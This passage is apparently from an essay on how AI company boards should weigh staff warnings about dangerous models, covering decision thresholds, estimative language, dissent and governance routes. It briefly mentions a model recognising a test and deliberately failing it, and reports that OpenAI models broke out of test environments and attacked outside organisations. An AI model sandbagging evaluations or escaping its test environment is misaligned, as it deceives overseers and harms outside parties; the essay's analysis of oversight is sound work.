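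For the invented company, suppose releasing a dangerous model with the present safeguards would lead to $5 billion of damage from cyberattacks. Holding the release for two weeks would cost $50 million and avert half the damage, because engineers could use the time to strengthen the safeguards. The action threshold for a hold is $50 million divided by $2.5 billion, or 2%. Cancelling the model would cost $2 billion and also avert half the damage, because other developers may soon release something similar. The threshold for cancelling is then 80%.

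| Evidence so far | Probability of danger | Hold (above 2%)? | Cancel (above 80%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 1% | No | No |
| One positive test | 7.5% | Yes | No |
| Positive repeat, same flaw | 11% | Yes | No |
| Positive repeat, independent | 39% | Yes | No |
| Negative repeat, independent | 1.8% | No | No |

On these figures, the board should hold the release now but not cancel it, and lift the hold if an independent repeat is negative. The hold will probably be short, since the repeat has only about a 15% chance of being positive. With three weeks to go, a quick repeat could settle the matter before the company has lost much of the $50 million.

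The 80% threshold comes from comparing cancelling with doing nothing, which makes cancelling look slightly easier to justify than it is. A board that can order a hold should compare cancelling with a hold instead. Even if cancelling averted 90% of the damage, it would save at most $2 billion more than a hold and cost $1.95 billion more, so the board would have to be 97.5% sure that the warning was correct.

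The rule also applies to a policy covering many tests. Suppose the company runs 100 such tests a year and, on average, one of the models is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so it flags an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year, along with about 10 of the 99 harmless ones. Holding every flagged release for the full two weeks would cost about $535 million a year and avert about $2 billion of damage. The policy is well worth its cost, even though about 12 of every 13 holds would prove unnecessary. Tetlock and Mellers note that people often judge a decision by its outcome rather than by how carefully someone made it, so staff may well remember the policy as a series of pointless delays.

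The same calculation can set the threshold for reporting. If evaluators lowered it to catch 95% of dangerous models, they would raise about 21 more false alarms a year, and the resulting holds would cost about $1.1 billion. Catching the additional dangerous models would avert less than $0.4 billion in losses, so the change would not be worthwhile. The change would be worthwhile if a hold cost only $10 million, so a company that can make its first response cheaper can justify acting on weaker warnings.

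### Who bears the loss

The calculation so far includes all of the damage, whoever suffers it. A company that counts only its own losses would set a higher threshold for a hold. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the $5 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the victims of the attacks bear the rest. Its threshold is $50 million divided by $250 million, or 20%. After one positive test it would go ahead with the release, because a hold would save it only about $19 million on average, less than the $50 million the hold would cost. The average saving for everyone, including the company, would be about $187 million.

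*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when firms release models that make cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and the firms do not fully take them into account. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that when outsiders bear part of the losses from security breaches, firms prefer to deploy at least as much AI as is best for society, and may prefer to deploy more.

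These arguments are theoretical and don't establish how large the gap is for any real developer. Outsiders also bear some of the cost of a delay, because customers wait longer for the model and some might have used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. But if a hold cost outsiders another $50 million, the threshold for society would only rise to 4%, still below 7.5%.

A company may also have more to lose than its direct costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. That gives each company a reason to be careful. But most of this loss would also fall on others, in this case its competitors, so the paper still expects companies to take too little care and suggests they need a way to police each other.

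Competition can make the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. A catastrophe would harm both rivals, whichever of them caused it, so neither can protect itself by waiting. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on when they deploy. In the cost-loss rule, e is close to zero because holding back averts almost none of the loss.

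Tan's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, an assumption that poorly fits a two-week delay to one product. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, rivals can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, but Tan replies that their model applies before a race has begun. OpenAI's decision to slow the development of Astra in August 2026 shows that a company in a competitive market will sometimes wait, although this is only one case.

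The gap is one reason for outside oversight. A board can examine a warning honestly, calculate correctly and still release a model that the public would want it to hold back. Making the company liable for all the damage would lower its threshold to 2%, if it could afford to pay. A government can also ask several developers to wait at the same time, which a single board cannot do.

### When the numbers are guesses

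No company has a reliable base rate for dangerous capabilities. Kaur describes the rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured. The board can still repeat its calculation with different base rates to see how much its decision depends on the one it assumed.

| Base rate | After one positive test | After an independent positive repeat | After an independent negative repeat |
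|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 39% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 16% |

One positive test justifies the decision to hold at any base rate above about 0.25%, so the board only has to decide whether more than one model in 400 is dangerous. A lower figure would be hard to defend after the cyber test results of 2026.

The decision to lift the hold is much more sensitive to the base rate. It is right only if the base rate is below about 1.1%, and nobody can tell 1% from 1.5% in a field this new. When a probability is this close to the threshold, the flood guidance advises decision-makers to weigh other considerations. It also advises them to consider a lower threshold when forecasts are unreliable, although Dale and Wicks accept that this brings more false alarms. A second independent negative result would be better still, because it would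 reduce the probability to 0.4%.

The hit rate and false-alarm rate are also uncertain, but a company can measure them. Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the ability, to see how often the test detects it. Developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. A company also needs to know how often the test flags harmless models. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones is nearly useless.

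A negative result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and fail it on purpose. If this reduced the repeat test's hit rate to 50%, a negative result would leave the probability of danger at 4.3%, and the hold should stay. Negative results are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so half as often, this regulator would need 915 answers, none of them harmful. If the rate were 0.01%, the regulator would need about 92,000.

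The $5 billion is also a guess, and it could be the average of very different outcomes, such as a 90% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 10% chance of $41 billion. The cost-loss rule uses only the average, but a company or a hospital system might survive a $1 billion loss and not a $41 billion one. Stephenson (2025), who studies warnings of extreme natural hazards, therefore derives the variance of the total loss as well as its average. A board could at least ask for the worst plausible figure as well as the expected one.

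### Irreversible steps

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as a single choice, but a board can often decide again next week with better information. Economists who study investment put a value on being able to decide later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that faces an irreversible cost and an uncertain return should usually demand more than a small expected profit before it commits. It may do better to wait, or to pay for a limited pilot and learn from it.

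A release can be irreversible in the same way. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back from people who have copied them. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off but cannot undo attacks that have already happened. Cancellation is also hard to reverse if the team moves to other work. Holding until the repeat keeps both release and cancellation possible, so it is worth somewhat more than the simple rule implies.

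Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and it can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a developer should pause to do safety research. Waiting for stronger models can make the research more productive, but it leaves the earlier period unprotected, and the danger continues during the pause. In the paper's main scenario, it is best to learn first. Holding back a release also leaves the company's own network exposed to the model, which is another reason to run the repeat in days rather than weeks.

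### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

A problem with the method is that when the possible loss L is large enough, even a very small probability justifies a measure almost regardless of its cost. If the damage in the example were $5 trillion instead of $5 billion, a hold would be justified at a probability of 0.002% and cancellation at 0.08%. The base rate of 1% would then be enough to cancel every model before anyone had tested it.

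Some economists think catastrophes call for a different approach. Tan cites work by Martin Weitzman and others in support of strong precautions when the chance of catastrophe is deeply uncertain, because the usual calculations become unreliable. One alternative is a risk ceiling, a limit on the probability of catastrophe that applies whatever the benefits. With a ceiling, the board doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, but somebody still has to estimate the probability and choose the limit. A ceiling of 1% a month would allow a risk of about 11% over a year, which many people would consider far too high.

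The opposite objection is that this kind of reasoning would justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands your money and threatens an enormous harm if you refuse. You are almost certain that the threat is empty, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an expected loss greater than the loss of your money. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could stop any release by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

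One reply to Pascal's mugging is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended this view, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. It prevents a tiny chance of enormous harm from dictating a decision, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a company could get below it by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

Under Bayes' rule, a description of a catastrophe should not by itself change the board's estimate of the danger. Anyone can describe a catastrophe whether or not one is coming, so the description has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The board should revise its estimate when a model passes a test that dangerous models pass eight times as often as harmless ones. It should also apply this reasoning to the harm that a delay could cause. A long hold might give the lead to a less careful competitor, and a board that counts the remote disasters that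 could follow from going ahead must also count those that could follow from waiting.

These replies deal with the mugger, but they do not help a board to dismiss the warning in the example, because its 7.5% probability is about the chance of drawing an ace from a pack of cards. They also do not settle what to do about a 1% chance of a true catastrophe, which is too likely to ignore but would stop almost everything under the cost-loss rule. A board that thinks its models could cause harm on that scale needs to agree on the highest risk it will accept before a warning arrives, because three weeks before a release its members will have strong reasons to accept more.

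## How to write a warning, and how to question the person who brings it

A board can compare the probability of danger with its action threshold only if somebody gives it a probability. People who bring warnings often use words instead, and different readers can take the same words to mean very different odds.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA's estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and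 found that they disagreed widely about how likely an attack was. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

Kent wanted to attach each expression to a range of numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. He reserved "possible" for important dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. He admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise writer's meaning. A survey that Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

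OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability is close in meaning to Kent's unmodified "possible". The wording is fair when nobody can estimate the odds, but a board cannot compare it with a threshold.

American intelligence analysts who express a probability in words must now choose from an official scale of terms. The scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, a directive from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

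| Term in ICD 203 | Probability | The invented company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | After a negative independent repeat (1.8%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | After one positive test (7.5%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | After a positive independent repeat (39%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

These words could easily mislead the company's board. After the first test the danger is "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to go ahead, but its probability is 7.5%, well above the 2% that justifies holding the release. After a second success on a repaired network, the danger is still "unlikely". The 2% threshold falls inside the lowest band, so the board cannot tell from "almost no chance" whether the danger is above or below 2%. The evaluator should therefore give the probability as a number,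 alongside the threshold for the measure the board is considering.

People don't always use a standard once it is written. In The Cipher Brief, an analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework, which the analyst considers restrictive and cumbersome.

### Probability and confidence

ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Two evaluators could both put the probability of a danger at 7.5%, one after hundreds of tests and the other after a single run and a guess at the base rate. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

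This has not worked very well. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University found that agencies used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, that most reports seemed to default to "moderate", and that the 2015 directive had not ended the confusion. Likelihood and confidence are also hard to keep apart. The paper considers it nonsensical, for example, to forecast with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow.

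An evaluator can avoid the labels by writing down how far one more test could move the estimate. If the estimate could move a long way in either direction, the board can see that the matter is unsettled and that it would learn a lot by waiting a few days for the result. Analysts working under ICD 203 are already supposed to identify evidence that would change their judgement.

### Warning as persuasion

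A precise warning can still fail to change anyone's mind. Proctor quotes a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Proctor is reviewing a book whose editors imply that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits. But someone who gives a good warning without considering how to convince the recipient will often waste it.

*Warning about War*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, examines warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Their theoretical chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), divides the content of warnings into claims about knowledge, relevance and action. An evaluator who reports only that the model completed the network-attack test has made a knowledge claim, and the executives must work out for themselves why it matters and what they could do.

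The book's conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most analytical reports either were not presented as warnings or hedged and buried the message. For this reason, several of the case studies that Proctor reviews recommend a separate warning document.

According to *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), the most effective warners tended to have a good track record and to have earned the decision-maker's trust through earlier contact. They also tended to share the decision-maker's broad outlook and to accept some professional risk. An evaluator whom the executives have never met can gain credibility by getting a respected colleague to co-sign the warning.

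Decision-makers also compare a warning with the cases they remember. Meyer suggests that European officials underestimated the coronavirus in early 2020 partly because they had planned for flu and many remembered Britain being accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. If the invented company's executives remember a startling result that came from a broken test, the evaluator should bring up that case and explain what is different this time.

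Meyer also recommends offering a range of actions. He thinks Imperial College's pandemic model was influential partly because it showed how deaths might develop under different policies. A warner who proposes something unthinkable can lose credibility, but an option that is left out may not get proper study. Britain at first considered a lockdown inconceivable and so did not examine it in depth. The evaluator could present both a two-week hold and cancellation, even if nobody expects the board to cancel.

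This evidence, mainly from foreign policy, is about what persuades people, and the same advantages would help a false warning. A board that relies on trust and a shared outlook will demand less evidence from familiar people than from a new evaluator who may have found something real. Meyer therefore gives leaders duties too, including making clear who is responsible for acting on a warning or deciding not to.

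### How close an evaluator should be to the executives

Intelligence officers have argued for more than 70 years about how closely analysts should work with the people they advise. Kent thought analysts needed distance to stay objective, while Robert Gates, who later led the CIA, warned that policymakers would not read analysis detached from their questions. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes good analysis as a balance between closeness and distance.

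During the Second World War, Kent led a team that worked through the night to finish studies of North African ports and railways in time for the Allied invasion. According to Davis (2002), in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, he wanted analysts to follow policymakers' concerns and deadlines, but to work in an independent unit with no policy agenda of their own.

Too much distance makes a warning late or irrelevant. An evaluator who doesn't know when the executives will commit to a release date may spend an extra week perfecting the report and deliver it after the executives have signed contracts with customers. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief notes that Kent considered analysis useless if it arrived too late or had no obvious link to a decision or a future threat.

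Too much closeness can lead to politicisation, in which analysts or their superiors bend a finding to suit a policy. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, admits that she gave in to this herself in Baghdad in 2005. Before briefing the president, a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks, and she printed the altered version.

She distinguishes four forms. Direct manipulation means changing a conclusion, as General William Westmoreland did in 1967 when he reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam. Indirect pressure is harder to prove because leaders only hint at the answer they want, for example by asking the same question repeatedly. Cherry-picking means passing on only the convenient evidence, and retaliation means punishing the analysts. An executive at an AI company could lower the evaluator's estimate, demand extra reviews only of alarming results, show the board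 only the runs in which the model failed, or dismiss the evaluator.

Curlee cites the political scientist Joshua Rovner's argument that politicisation usually begins when a leader has oversold a policy and needs the analysis to match. An announced release date could have the same effect. It makes sense for executives to tell evaluators which decision is coming and when, and for evaluators to keep control of the wording of their findings.

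### A one-page form

If everyone who brings a warning uses the same short form, the board depends less on how well each person writes or speaks. The evaluator in the running example might fill it in as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did we observe? | The unreleased model completed the network-attack test in our only run. No earlier model has completed it. The full log is attached. |
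| What is the harmless explanation? | One machine had a wrong setting, which may have given the model access that a real network would block. |
| How probable is the danger? | About 7.5%. This assumes that 1 in 100 models reaching this test can attack such networks. If 5 in 100 can, the figure is 30%. |
| What would change the estimate? | Success on the repaired network would raise it to 39%, and failure would lower it to 1.8%. If the fault would let in half of all harmless models, the present figure is 1.6%. |
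| What decision do we need, and by when? | Whether to hold the release, for two weeks at most, while we repeat the test. A hold is worth its cost above 2%. We need an answer by Friday, because stronger safeguards could take two weeks to build and the release is in three. |
| Who disagrees? | The engineer who runs the test network thinks the fault explains everything and puts the danger at 1%, the same as before the test. Her reasons are attached. |

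Most of these entries follow ICD 203, which requires analysts to state their assumptions, consider other explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements. The line about the decision is harder to get right, because ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their findings to favour a policy, whereas Meyer finds that decision-makers respond better to warnings with recommendations. The form reduces this conflict if the board has already set the 2% threshold, because the evaluator then only has to report whether the estimate is above or below it and need not argue for a hold.

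A form can also make a guess look like a measurement, so the evaluator should state the assumed base rate next to the probability, where the board can challenge it. An evaluator who cannot give a number should write "possible, odds unknown" and still send the form. Requiring a number would delay reports of unfamiliar dangers, which a board most needs to hear about early.

### What the decision-maker should ask

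The most useful question to ask the evaluator is "What would you expect to see if this warning were false?" If the faulty machine explains the result, the log should show the model getting in through that machine, and older models should also succeed when they face the same fault. Either finding would count against the warning. If the evaluator would expect the same evidence whether the warning is true or false, the board should not change its estimate based on that evidence.

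Several other questions help to show how much the evidence is worth:

- What did you see yourself, and what have you inferred from it?
- How many times did you run the test, and have you left out any results?
- Was the fault there when the earlier models failed?
- What probability would each of your colleagues give?
- What result would make you withdraw the warning?
- What do we lose if we decide a week later?

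The board should ask the colleagues separately, before they hear one another's answers. Kent discovered how much the members of his board disagreed only because he asked them for their odds.

The board should also question people who bring reassurance, as Meyer recommends. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers put their hardest questions to the engineers who wanted to delay. If an executive blames the faulty machine, the board should ask what they would expect to see if the model really were dangerous. If the answer is a successful attack on the test network, the evaluator has just reported one, so the executive needs further evidence that the fault was responsible.

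### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

When everyone in a meeting agrees, a common remedy is to ask one person to argue the other side. The Catholic Church gave this role its name in 1587, when it began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the others were preprogrammed. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether presented as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Participants who faced the sincere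 dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to agree with it. Participants proposed more and better solutions to a management problem when they faced the sincere dissenter than when they faced any of the devil's advocates, even the one who had been asked to argue for something they already believed.

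Real disagreement also worked better than a devil's advocate in other experiments. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. A member who actually preferred another option did more than a devil's advocate to stop the group from looking mainly for information that supported its favourite.

A devil's advocate can still help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people made better judgements with a devil's advocate than without one. The role may work best as a supplement to real disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing choice when their members disagreed from the start and also used a devil's advocate.

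These were short exercises in small groups, and Nemeth measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they reached the right decision. A board could still reasonably look for a sincere dissenter before appointing an artificial one. In the example, it should invite both the evaluator and the engineer who blames the fault.

If nobody disagrees, the board could ask for a serious written case against its preferred decision. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing up why buying it would be a mistake and then answer questions about what they wrote. She considers this close to real dissent, but the example comes from only one company.

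Some red teams argue against a plan, and Nemeth suspects that they share the weakness of other role-play. In AI, a red team more often attacks a model or its safeguards, and its members' sincerity matters much less because their attacks produce new evidence. A team that tried to reproduce the model's success without the fault would help the board more than a team that only debated it.

Dissent channels let staff record a disagreement or complain of bias outside the normal chain of command. The evidence on them comes from individual cases, and the best-known are discouraging. Before the Iraq war, Curlee writes, disputed claims about weapons reached the public while the analysts' dissents stayed classified. Intelligence Community Directive 203 later provided for an ombuds to hear complaints, but that official reports within the office of the director of national intelligence, who may be the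 one pressuring analysts. Successes would rarely become public, so these cases don't show how often such channels work. They do suggest that a dissent should appear on the same page as the finding it disputes, and that the channel must bypass the person the complaint is about. Staff will also need protection from retaliation before they use it.

### Motive

An evaluator who raises an alarm may gain a bigger budget for the safety team or a reputation for foresight, and an executive may gain a bonus or a lead over a competitor if no one is alarmed. Meyer notes that senior officials are trained to look for the interest behind a claim, partly because so many warnings come with requests for money.

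A dispute in Washington shows how little such suspicions settle. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American agencies, cast doubt on the links the White House had drawn between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting heads. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Curlee, who had commissioned the assessment while working at the White House, considers the firing blatant politicisation. Each side had reasons to accuse the other, but neither accusation is evidence about what Venezuela's government did.

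A biased or careless process can also produce a correct finding. CIA director John Ratcliffe criticised the agency's assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review found real problems, including a rushed timetable, but points out that a bipartisan Senate committee examined the same assessment and supported it.

Motive is still a good reason to check how someone selected the evidence. Suppose the invented evaluator had secretly run the test five times and reported only the one success. A harmless model would succeed at least once in five independent runs about 41% of the time, so the report would raise the probability of danger from 1% to only 2.4%, rather than 7.5%. If the board also knew about the four failures, the probability would fall to about 0.02%. An executive could mislead the board in the other direction by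 showing it only one failed run out of five, since a dangerous model would fail at least once about two-thirds of the time. The board can guard against both kinds of selection by asking for the results of every run and having someone with no stake in the release repeat the test.

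## How a warning gets from staff to the board

A clear warning on one page still has to reach someone who can act on it. The best-known report of staff warning an AI company's board directly concerns OpenAI in November 2023. There is little evidence that this warning had any effect, or even that the board received it.

### OpenAI and the Q* letter

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and four days after the dismissal the company decided to take him back. The next day, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) gave a possible explanation for the dismissal. It reported that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could solve maths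 problems at grade-school level. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence.

The story relied on two unnamed people, who described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who had supposedly written it did not respond. One of the two people said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had acknowledged the letter in a message to staff. OpenAI replied that Murati had only told staff about certain media stories and had not commented on their accuracy.

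The same night, The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received such a letter. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same thing and added that it was not clear anyone had written such a letter, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

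All of these sources were anonymous, so the later accounts from named people count for more. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, denied that a technical advance had frightened them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She and her colleagues had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she again blamed a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

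OpenAI's independent directors certainly received one long written complaint, a 52-page memo from Ilya Sutskever, who was both the company's chief scientist and a board member. He testified in 2025 that they had asked for it. In it, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her account with the other people involved. He suggested people the board might talk to, but could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

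After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the previous board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

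OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the board that commissioned it had an interest in closing the matter. Toner and McCauley had the opposite interest. They argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies like OpenAI could not govern themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the new board publicly rejected their claim that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. Neither side says that an alarming discovery caused the dismissal. Researchers may well have been worried about Q*, and some may have written their worries down, but nobody has produced a letter, and no director has said that one influenced the vote.

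Safety still mattered to the dispute, because directors cannot oversee safety if the chief executive doesn't tell them what is happening. The 2023 board had the power to dismiss Altman but no reliable way to find out what his staff knew, and it then acted on a memo based largely on second-hand information. Sutskever later said that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but is "an invitation for further investigation".

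### Who can reach the board and who can stop a release

OpenAI has since given its board more formal power. After the WilmerHale review, it set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In October 2025 it made further commitments to the attorney general of Delaware, where it is registered, in return for permission to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the business's board.

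The committee's access to information is more limited than its powers. When it took its present form in 2024, OpenAI's senior management was to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, according to The Decoder. The 2025 commitments let Kolter attend the business's board meetings and see whatever safety information its directors receive. If executives withheld a warning from those directors, he would not learn of it through any of these arrangements.

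Warnings have stopped with executives before. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, adds that before the models reached Hugging Face, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of test environments.

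Anthropic relies more on who appoints the directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. The trust cannot itself stop a release, and replacing directors takes longer than three weeks. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust should make directors more willing to listen, but it does little to help a particular warning reach them.

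Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how staff warnings reach the board. The May 2025 version let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to a designated executive, the responsible scaling officer, and promised a route to a director if the complaint was about that officer. The officer and the chief executive decided whether to go ahead with a model whose dangerous abilities were in question. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

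| Company | Published route for staff | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anonymous hotline | Executives, the Safety and Security Committee or the full board |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Anonymous report to the responsible scaling officer, or to a director if it concerns that officer | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, or the board |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) | No route to the parent company's board | Internal governance bodies |

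The hypothetical evaluator could not count on going straight to the board at any of these companies. Reporting a surprising test result to a hotline or compliance officer would also be awkward, because the evaluator isn't accusing anyone of misconduct.

Most other developers have published less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. These scores measure what companies have written down, and they may do more or less in practice.

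### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
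2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last layer matters most for an internal warning. If a company implements it as written, its safety team will report to a committee of directors as well as to executives. An evaluator whose manager had suppressed a result could also show it to the external auditor, who reports to the same committee.

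The companies later agreed on deadlines, which the White House published in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

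The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will face some embarrassment but will not have broken any law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The deadlines at least give outsiders something to check in January.

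### Legal protection for the warner

Staff may keep quiet if they could lose their job or their shares by speaking up. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed, as Hetzner reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger or using contracts to silence them. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists, such as the Axios reporter who described the fears of Anthropic and OpenAI staff in November 2026.

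The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

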